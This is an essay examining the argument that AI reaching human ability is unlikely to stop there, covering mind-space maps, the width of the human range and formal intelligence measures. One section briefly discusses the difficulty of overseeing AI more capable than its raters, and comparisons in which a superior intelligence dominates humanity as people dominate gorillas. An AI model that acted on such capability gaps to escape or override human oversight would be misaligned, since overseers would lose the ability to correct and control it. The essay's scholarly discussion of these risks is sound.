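# The possible-minds argument: why an AI that reaches human level is unlikely to stop there

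## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Defenders of the possible-minds argument hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) that reaches human ability is unlikely to stop there. Many people treat human ability as the goal of the field and also, often without noticing, as its upper limit. Defenders reply that nothing marks it as the limit, because human minds are one small family among all the minds that could exist, and they evolved under constraints, such as the size of a skull, that do not apply to a machine.

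Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human minds fill a small part of the space of possible minds, which is the set of all systems, natural or artificial, that could count as minds.
2. Some of the other minds in that space are more capable than any human, and people can build some of them.
3. The methods that bring an AI to human level do not give out there.
4. Developers will go on using those methods.

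Conclusion: human level is unlikely to be the last step in AI progress.

"Space" is a metaphor in which each mind is a point, and the more alike two minds are, the closer together they lie. Premise 1 puts all human minds in one small region, but this proves very little on its own, since human minds could be rare among possible minds and also the most capable of them. The conclusion follows from the other three premises without premise 1, which matters only as support for premise 2. If evolution reached the human region by a particular and rather accidental route, it would be a coincidence for the most capable possible minds to lie exactly there. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in premise 2, in premise 3 given premise 2, and in premise 4 given both, should be at least 73 per cent confident in the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is well short of certainty, which is why the conclusion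 is worded as "unlikely".

Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that minds above human level are possible. Premises 3 and 4 add that these minds are reachable by the way people build AI. None of the premises concerns speed, so the conclusion would be true whether an AI moved past human level over a month or over a century.

A second strand of the argument is that an AI might outperform people even if it thought no better than they do. Suppose AI progress ended with a system that reasons exactly as well as a competent person. Because the system would be software, its owners could run it faster than a brain, start many copies from the same stored file, give it a larger and more exact memory, and rely on it not to tire. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates the two strands by stipulating that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. So a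 reader who rejects premise 2, and thinks that human reasoning is as good as reasoning gets, can still accept the second strand.

### Human level and related terms

An AI is at *human level* at a task when its performance falls within the *human range*, the span from an untrained person to the best person alive. In chess, that range runs from someone who has just learned the rules to the world champion. A program that beats most club players but loses to grandmasters is therefore at human level in chess, even if it cannot translate a sentence.

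The range of human intelligence looks wide or narrow depending on what it is compared with. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the scale of intelligence as it appears in everyday life, a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then draws a longer line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The second drawing is a useful corrective, but nobody measured the stretch beyond Einstein, so it illustrates premise 2 without being evidence for it.

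A *natural stopping point* is a level at which progress would end because of how minds or training methods work, not because people chose to stop. If a system trained to imitate human writing could never write better than its best examples, the best human writing would be a natural stopping point for that method. A treaty against training larger systems might halt progress at the same level, but that would not make it a natural stopping point, because people would have chosen to stop there.

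*Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. A chess engine that no person can beat doesn't qualify, because it exceeds people in only one domain. A superintelligent system would far outperform leading specialists in fields as different as physics, law, programming and negotiation. Chalmers suggests that the gap between such a system and the most intelligent human should be at least as large as the gap between that human and a mouse. The possible-minds argument has a much weaker conclusion, which would be true even if the machine were only slightly better than the best people.

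### Where the argument came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits the mathematician I. J. Good, once chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, as perhaps the first to state the essentials. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems.

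The same paper contains a less famous passage that is closer to this argument. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that the builders could have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He didn't derive the factor of two. The idea behind it is that whatever engineering gets a machine to ordinary human ability will keep working if somebody pays for more of it. This is an early form of premise 3, and it doesn't involve one machine designing another.

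Good also made most of the points in the second strand. He expected computers to outpace the brain by a factor of "say a million" in pulses per second, though he warned that the brain does far more in parallel. He pointed out that neurons are unreliable and that a machine made of reliable parts would have an advantage. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. A machine of his day could already store that many, but retrieving the right one was the hard part. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had argued that machines able to communicate could act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech.

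Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, would occur by 2021, and that he later disowned the estimate. Missed dates like these are evidence against "quick" but not against "possible". They are relevant to "reachable" only to the extent that the forecaster had a particular method in mind.

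Good argued from engineering and cost. The idea of a space of possible minds came from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that Sloman's phrase covers minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, biological forms that could have evolved but never did, and artificial minds, however they are built. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equated minds with software and set out to prove that there are infinitely many. That supports the idea of a large space, but all of those minds could be less intelligent than a human. The argument's usual illustration comes from Yudkowsky, who in 2008 showed the human species as a tiny dot on a map of this space.

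Chalmers then divided these loosely related ideas into three premises that an opponent could deny separately. They are an equivalence premise (there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human), an extension premise (soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and an amplification premise (soon after that there will be superintelligence). The possible-minds argument assumes that an AI has reached human level and supports the extension premise without the word "soon". Chalmers's own case for the extension premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Google DeepMind's safety planning now explicitly assumes "no human ceiling".

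Chalmers also described two ways to resist the argument. Humans might lie "at a limit point in intelligence space", either because no system could be more intelligent or because no easy path leads from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Or greater intelligence might be possible, but the human capacity to create intelligence might stop at exactly human level. Chalmers found neither idea very plausible in advance, though he thought both worth recording. He set aside disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which he called defeaters and which are ways for premise 4 to fail.

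By the 2010s the claim was common among people who worried about AI. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* states that human ability "is not a natural plateau for intelligence", and quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge's answer when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly." Bostrom's book brought the idea to a much wider public. Carlsmith (2021) drew on it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He writes that human cognition is "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the brain has limited cells, energy, signalling speed and memory, and other possible systems are free of some or all of those constraints. He adds that cognitive ability already varies considerably among people and between species, and that machines have surpassed people at particular tasks such as calculation.

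### MIRI's formulation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, states the argument bluntly in *The Problem*. Its first key point is "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." The paper gives several reasons, but they do not all support the same claim.

Some considerations bear on premise 2. MIRI's researchers argue that people are far from optimal at core scientific abilities such as mental arithmetic, and that evolution never selected brains for such work. The human birth canal also limited the brain's growth, because it can widen only so much before it interferes with walking upright. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power, however, sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

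The track record is meant to show that AI methods do not stop improving at human level, as premise 3 requires. When people have automated a computational task, the machines have generally ended up far better and faster at it than any person. MIRI cites board games and the prediction of protein structures as recent cases. At the board game Go, MIRI says, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, passed every human player after three days of training that included no human games. MIRI thinks it would be "incredibly strange" if a pattern that held for every skill AI is already good at broke for the remaining skills. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the skills AI is already good at are the ones on which the methods worked, so they are not a fair sample of all skills. Original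 research also lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has.

Other reasons belong to the second strand. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, though they use far more energy for the work they do. Computers can hold far more in memory, and current systems already write prose and code much faster than any human can. These advantages don't establish whether machines will reason better than people, but MIRI still relies heavily on this strand. Its minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. MIRI acknowledges that such a nation would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time. The last reason is that developers can quickly redesign a digital system, and the system could eventually redesign itself, which leads back to Good's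 feedback loop.

From these premises, MIRI concludes that AI is much less likely to "get stuck for a long period of time" at the level of the best human scientists and engineers. It also expects the step from human-level generality to superintelligence to come quickly. The absence of a ceiling at human level isn't enough to support this claim about speed. The document ends by calling for an international halt, which would make premise 4 false.

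### Two claims that often come attached

Writers who use the picture of mind space often draw a second conclusion from it, that an AI would have goals foreign to human ones. They reason that if human minds are a small region, human values are perhaps one too, and a system built by other means could land anywhere. An AI's goals are a separate question from its abilities, since it could pass human level with familiar goals or get stuck below it with very strange ones. The LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* illustrates the difference with two arguments, one that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and so we should not build it, the other that a powerful AI could save millions of lives and so we should. Both rest on the unstated assumption that the AI would choose to do these things. MIRI argues that an AI would have the wrong goals in a separate part of its document and on separate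 grounds, chiefly that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot reliably instil the goals they intend.

The argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Human engineers could make all the improvements at their own pace, and AI would still pass human level. An explosion depends on a further assumption, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He describes one way it could fail, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, these increases total about 21 per cent. That falls well short of an explosion, but every machine in the series is still above human level, because the first was already more intelligent than any person. Carlsmith's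 case for concern also puts little weight on machines that improve themselves.

### Why it matters for oversight

If the argument is right, people will eventually have to oversee systems more capable than they are. A common way to make AI systems behave well is to train them towards answers that people rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When OpenAI announced a team to work on the problem in July 2023, it wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Oversight would be easier if AI stopped at human level, but the problem would remain. A reviewer as able as the system can check its work given enough time, but may not have enough time to check the work of a thousand fast copies.

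Some writers who see a larger danger draw comparisons with other primates. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he compares people with gorillas, one species dominating the planet and the other close to annihilation. Carlsmith, who thinks that building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire", finds the version with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also didn't steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. He says it is a substantial further question whether they will control enough of it.

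## In what sense human minds are a small region

Premise 1 is that human minds occupy a small part of the space of possible minds. This could mean that human minds share one design, that they are a small fraction of all possible minds, or that the least and most able people are close in ability. The claim that they share one design is easy to defend. The fraction is undefined until someone chooses a way to count minds, and people still disagree about how close humans are in ability.

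### Three ways to draw the space

In 1984, Sloman proposed mapping the space of possible minds. He wanted researchers to compare systems in detail instead of sorting things into those with minds and those without. In Yampolskiy's summary of the plan, researchers would survey what different minds can do, then look at which virtual machines (the software level of a system, as opposed to its hardware) could explain those abilities. Sloman expected the space to have many sharp breaks.

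Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) describes the task more fully. Researchers need to understand niches (the sets of requirements that minds have to meet), designs (the ways of meeting them), and the relations between the two. A bee and a baboon, for example, occupy different niches and have different designs. Sloman thinks the space of artificial designs is even larger than the biological one, because fewer constraints apply to it. He also complains that the field lacks good concepts for comparing complex designs. Without a scale for measuring the distance between designs, calling them "close together" or "far apart" was a matter of judgement.

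Yudkowsky's map shows humanity as a dot inside a series of larger regions. The first contains transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than people but would still be people in some recognisable sense. Around that is the region of posthuman minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow into. All of these lie within a sphere of minds-in-general, which also includes possible AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits in a still larger space of optimisation processes, meaning anything that searches out effective solutions, with or without a mind. Natural selection is outside the sphere but within this larger space, because it produces complicated machinery without thinking.

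Yampolskiy equates minds with software because, if materialism is true, a program can accurately simulate a human or animal mind. A program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so every mind corresponds to a whole number, though some whole numbers correspond to no mind. To show that there are infinitely many possible minds, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N and copies it with the favourite number changed to N+1, and so on.

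In principle, a simple procedure could produce the whole list by going through the numbers in order and keeping each one that encodes a mind. But Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Being a mind is presumably such a property, so no test would work for every number. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test, which would make the procedure workable but exclude any mind that takes longer than the limit to identify.

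### Alike in design

Human brains have the same main parts in much the same arrangement. Yudkowsky expects this because humans reproduce sexually. A child's brain develops from a mixture of two parents' genes, which would rarely work if the parents' brains had very different structures. Engineers who build AIs don't have to make their designs compatible in this way.

Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with usable energy and is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. He says a person and a petunia have at least this in common, while two AI designs might have less. The example is weaker than it looks, because things made of the same parts can still be very different, as a brick cathedral and a brick garage are. The shared ATP synthase shows that people and petunias have a common ancestor. A simpler and better argument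 is that all humans inherited the same brain plan, which an AI need not have.

Sloman would probably object to drawing human minds as a dot. He points out that what a human can be aware of soon after birth differs from what the same person can be aware of one, five, ten or fifty years later, and he counts brain-damaged people among the varieties of mind worth studying. Yampolskiy calls human minds "very homogeneous" and the differences between them trivial compared with the full range of possible minds. I see no real conflict between these views, because human minds can differ in interesting ways and still occupy a small region of a space that also includes the minds of bees, extraterrestrials and software.

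So premise 1 is true if it is about variety. But we can't infer from the size of the space which part of it engineers will reach. Yampolskiy notes that the minds human engineers have designed make up another tiny region of that space.

### Few in number

Yampolskiy also makes the point by counting. About 7 billion humans were alive when he wrote, and about 100 billion had ever lived. He compares these numbers with an infinite number of possible minds, and any finite number is a vanishing share of an infinite one. As he says, the same is true of dogs and insects. It would also be true of the hundred billion cleverest minds that could exist, so we learn nothing particular about humans from the comparison.

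The share of possible minds that have the human design, counting people who were never born and software versions of people, has no definite value. This is because a random draw from an endless list of minds can't give each one the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the probabilities would add up to infinity, and if it were exactly zero, they would add up to zero, but probabilities have to add up to one.

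Someone might instead go down the list and watch what share of the first thousand minds have the human design, then of the first million, and so on. The result depends on the order of the list. Write H1, H2, H3 and so on for minds with the human design, and X1, X2, X3 for all the others. There are infinitely many of each if we allow software copies with ever larger favourite numbers. Here are two ways to number them:

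- H1, X1, H2, X2, H3, X3, and so on. Half of all minds have the human design.
- H1, then 999 of the X minds, then H2, then the next 999, and so on. One mind in a thousand has the human design.

Both lists contain the same minds, each once. Their order depends on the encoding, the rule that turns minds into numbers, and nothing about minds favours one encoding over another. Giving short programs more weight than long ones produces probabilities that add up to one, but a program's length depends on the programming language, so the probabilities still depend on the choice of encoding.

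Yudkowsky at one point considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. This makes the list finite, so every entry could have an equal chance of being drawn. The fraction that is human would still depend on the description language and the trillion-bit limit. A random draw would usually produce one of the longest descriptions allowed, whatever minds are like, because slightly more than half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly a trillion bits long. The claim that humans are a tiny fraction of all possible minds is therefore best read as meaning that other designs could differ from ours in a great many ways.

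### Whether most possible minds are smarter

The size of the space of possible minds does not imply that most of them are more intelligent than ours, though some writers make this inference. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) treat the space as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, observe that human minds can perform only a limited number of these, and conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They make the claim in passing, in a paper mainly about whether long-lived minds would run out of things to enjoy.

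The premise is about how many algorithms people cannot perform, so it doesn't support a conclusion about how good those algorithms are. Most possible recipes have never been tried, but it doesn't follow that most of them taste better than the ones people cook. "The majority" also requires a way of counting, which, as we have just seen, an endless list of minds doesn't provide.

If anything, the recipe comparison makes the inference look stronger than it is. A program made of randomly chosen binary digits will almost certainly crash, loop for ever or produce rubbish, because a useful program needs many parts that fit together, and few arrangements of the digits supply them.

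Ziesche and Yampolskiy's conclusion would still fail if they excluded useless programs on the grounds that they aren't minds, because one of Yampolskiy's own proofs that there are infinitely many minds can be turned against it. He takes a mind and adds a delay after every step of its computation, one nanosecond for the first version, two for the second, and so on. However brilliant the original mind, only finitely many of the delayed versions would finish a given task with a deadline before a competent person does, so a human would beat infinitely many of them. Chalmers, who doesn't count speed as intelligence, could get the same result by giving each successive version a longer list of questions that it answers wrongly.

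Concluding from this that most possible minds are less intelligent than humans would be the same mistake as concluding that most are more intelligent.

Yampolskiy makes a related, stronger argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so no human could ever fully understand them. This seems right, but a mind with more states is not necessarily more capable. For example, a dull mind that can store a trillion-digit number has a great many possible states.

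### What the map does support

Ziesche and Yampolskiy compare the insight that human minds are a small region of the possible ones to the Copernican revolution, borrowing the comparison from an earlier paper by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. The comparison is apt, but it supports less than they want. Moving the Earth out of the centre removed a reason for measuring everything else from the Earth, but it did not show that any other planet was larger.

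The map of possible minds removes the presumption that the best human is at the top of the scale of ability. That presumption is easy to make because people wrote the tests and named the levels. Someone who expects AI to stop at human level therefore needs to give a reason, perhaps a physical limit or something about how developers train these systems. The map can't show that all such reasons are bad.

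It also gives some support to the first half of premise 2, the claim that minds more capable than any human are possible. Yudkowsky's own moral is that we shouldn't generalise over all minds. There are some two-to-the-trillionth-power designs of a trillion bits or fewer, and a claim about all minds is false if even one of them is an exception. The first half of premise 2 is true if just one possible mind is more capable than the best human, so denying it requires the very bold claim that none is.

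These chances are not independent, however. If some law of logic or physics prevented one design from exceeding human ability, it could easily prevent all of them. The second half of premise 2, that people can build such a mind, also doesn't follow from the mind being possible. In the same way, a list of all possible texts would include great plays that nobody knows how to write.

### Close together in ability

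Yudkowsky's other diagram, the long line with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, makes a different claim. It concerns ability, and it says that the whole human range is short compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. (Whether a single line can rank minds at all is a separate difficulty.)

The width of the human range matters to the argument because, if AI progress will stop somewhere and we have no idea where, it is less likely to stop within a narrow range. The chance of stopping at human level would be 1% if the human range covered a hundredth of the scale on which progress might stop, and 50% if it covered half. The conclusion that AI is unlikely to stop at human level could still hold if the human range were wide, but it would need better support from the other premises.

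Many people also conclude from the diagram that an AI would cross the human range almost at once. They reason that the brains of the least and most able people are nearly identical, so a small change in design must be enough to get from one to the other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks this reasoning is wrong, because the smartest humans may just be better copies of the same design.

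Grace gives the example of a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. Getting it to two miles per hour wouldn't mean it will soon go as fast as the best ones. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs, so an afternoon of tinkering will fix it. Your car contains none of that work, and Grace estimates that it would take something like two centuries.

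She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI became more capable than a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to become more capable than living ones.

The objection rests on the biology of harmful mutations, which arise in each generation and which natural selection removes over time. If many of them impair thinking, ability will always vary across the population, by an amount that depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm each does and how strongly selection favours intelligence. We would see this variation whether improving on the human design was easy or nearly impossible, so we can't infer from it which is true. Grace notes that this argument would fail if the harm from a typical mutation matched the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human, and that people may differ for other reasons as well.

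One reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already had. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it when so much effort is going into the field. I find this answer less convincing for trained systems than for hand-built ones, because the same design can produce a poor system after a short training run and a good one after a long run.

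None of this is an argument against minds above human level. Grace told another reader that she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but doesn't see how the similarity of human brains suggests it. Her account may slightly support premise 2. If people differ in ability because some have more faults, then the most able people presumably have some too, and a human without them would be more able still.

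### Measuring the human range

AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, questions the diagram itself in *The range of human intelligence*. Human performance at most tasks goes down to zero, since some people are in a coma, and AI Impacts' impression is that other people fill the range from there to world champion. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI programs have also tended to take decades to cross the human range at board games.

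The range looks wide from these figures, though AI Impacts acknowledges that learning and non-cognitive skills may account for much of it. The figures cover only the human range and below, and AI Impacts does not address how far the scale extends above humans.

In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to reconcile the common sense of Yudkowsky's diagram with Grace's evidence. He accepts that mutations could explain why people differ, but he is puzzled that the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems immeasurably greater than the one between an ordinary person and Einstein.

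Alexander considers whether chess is just an unnatural task for a brain. A girl whose parents allow only Minecraft on her powerful gaming computer could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be terribly slow however good the computer was. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and good players have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But driving ought to suit the brain much better than chess does, and in 2017 his impression was that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst and the best human drivers. He also wonders whether machines are far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, but then it seems odd that the average should fall within the human range so often.

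That leaves the possibility that the human range really is enormous. Alexander imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. The idiot is still far smarter than the chimp, but most of the scale lies within the human range. Alexander invented these scores, and the nearest thing he can find to a real measure can support either drawing. This is the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger if we compare ratios, since the chimp's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is only three times the chimp's. If we subtract instead, the step from chimp to human is larger, at 5 points against 2.

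Alexander notes that if the range of human intelligence is huge, evolution produced it in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent and then easy to make bigger. This is awkward for anyone who finds a huge range reassuring because AI would have to improve more to cross it.

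A participant in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, also argues for a wide range, estimating that the gap between the best and worst humans is about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys. The participant concedes that the evidence is a single psychology paper from the 1960s.

The best evidence on the other side is much older. In *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler (1935) asked how much people differ. According to Stephenson's (1936) review of the same title, he used about ninety sets of data that others had collected, covering from about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. He imagined each thousand people ranked from lowest to highest, dropped the two extremes, and divided the 999th person's measurement by the 2nd person's.

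| Capacity or trait | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

People differ by a factor of only two or three, so a yard of rocket cars in which the best are a hundred times as fast as the worst would be a poor model of them. These small ratios are a fair reply to anyone who thinks the human range is vast, and they support Yudkowsky's drawing. But they don't affect Grace's main point, because even if the slow cars went half as fast as the quick ones, the difference between a sound copy and a faulty one would be very weak evidence of how hard it is to design a better car.

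The size of these ratios depends on the units of measurement. Stephenson agreed with Wechsler that people differ less than we imagine, but he thought the small ratios could be trusted only for physical traits. At University College London, some 400 students a year took an intelligence test as part of the entrance examination, and the corresponding scores there were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He wrote that adding questions would increase the ratio, because the quick students would keep scoring while the slow ones would hardly score at all.

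The ratio also depends on where the scale puts zero. Wechsler's ratio for body temperature is 1.04, but the same spread in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, would give a ratio below 1.01. Nobody knows where zero intelligence would fall on an IQ scale, so a ratio of 2.30 between two IQ scores doesn't mean that one person is 2.3 times as intelligent as the other.

Wechsler opened his book with Einstein, Pasteur and Shakespeare, but his measure drops the highest person in every thousand, so it leaves out the people in the diagram. According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that in genius a slight advantage in capacity leads to a vast difference in output. This could reconcile his small ratios with Shockley's large ones. If a piece of research needs four separate capacities that multiply together, and one person has 2.5 times as much of each as another, the first will produce about 39 times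 as much (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). Few people are near the top in all four, so the usual gap would be smaller.

The more serious limitation for the possible-minds argument is that we can't infer from a ratio between two people how much higher than both it is possible to go. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners cover 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones. That range is narrow, and we know that much higher speeds are possible only because we have seen horses and cars.

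## What it means for a mind to be above human level

Premise 2 says that some possible minds are more capable than any human, but no instrument measures a mind's capability the way a stopwatch measures a runner's speed. If capability comes in many kinds that don't add up to one quantity, it is unclear what "more capable" means, or what it would mean for AI to stop at human level.

### The attack on a single scale

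In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a horse and a parrot. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also thinks that minds, like machines, involve trade-offs. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does, and he expects no single AI to beat us at every mental task.

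Kelly himself says that squirrels are better than humans at remembering acorns, so "meaningless" is too strong. His examples show that we can compare minds one ability at a time, though they do cast doubt on an overall ranking.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against the linear model, in which AI moves along a single scale from narrow systems, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence. They call human level a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard".

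The benchmark of "human level" shifts because people revise it once a machine meets it. Many regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. The benchmark is also vague because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Someone could sort all cognitive work into types of task, give each type a weight, and combine a system's scores into a single number, but another equally plausible set of weights would produce a very different number. The benchmark is arguably unprincipled too, because it makes one species' pattern of strengths the standard for every mind. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, just as people have it although they can't detect electrical fields in water.

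The first complaint is about people's habits, which they could correct by setting the benchmark in advance. The third is much weaker when people are open about their interest in humans. A hospital that asks whether a program reads X-rays better than its radiologists isn't treating radiologists as the standard for all minds. Vagueness is the serious problem, because it affects any attempt to add different abilities together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that IQ tests don't help. Language models can score above the human average on them, but it would be a mistake to infer that the models are as capable as people in general.

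They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with errors that few humans would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which may mislabel a picture after a change imperceptible to people. Experiments suggest that the classifier is responding consistently to features we can't see. A ridiculous mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system is generally stupid, just as falling for optical illusions is poor evidence that a person is.

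Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture, so they think a general superintelligence is less likely than a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others. The different architecture is a good reason to expect an AI's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect some of them to fall below human level, since they could be uneven and still all exceed ours.

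### The best-known formal scale

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to supply the single number. They began with an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and selects the next action. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.
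- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Chess is one environment, and guessing the result of two coin tosses is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
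- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, just as nobody can draw fairly from an endless list of minds. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

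IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it is excellent in one environment and useless in the rest. A crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would beat it. AIXI would get the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward over all the weighted environments, and no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well.

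The more basic problem is that the ranking depends on the reference machine. Suppose only two environments matter, a maze and a card game. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B the reverse.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the maze | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Shortest program for the card game | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| A's score | 0.116 | 0.041 |
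| B's score | 0.041 | 0.116 |

A's score on the first machine is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.116, nearly three times B's. On the second machine, B leads by the same margin, though neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine can alter K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how large it can be. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward for ever or none. A permissible choice of weights gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent that happens to choose correctly then scores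 above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. Weights chosen in a similar way can give AIXI a score close to zero, and can give an agent that does nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Nobody would choose such a machine except to distort the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test by sampling random programs from one simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They acknowledge that this is only one data point.

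*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. Using a more natural machine wouldn't solve this problem. A physics laboratory or a trade negotiation presumably takes far more than 100 bits, so two agents could have nearly identical scores and still differ enormously in how well they do the work people most want from advanced AI.

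### Dominance

The possible-minds argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. One mind *dominates* another if it does at least as well at every task and better at some. The dominating mind has a higher overall score whatever positive weights we give to chess, cooking and every other task. Dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked, such as a squirrel and a person, but premise 2 doesn't depend on a complete ranking.

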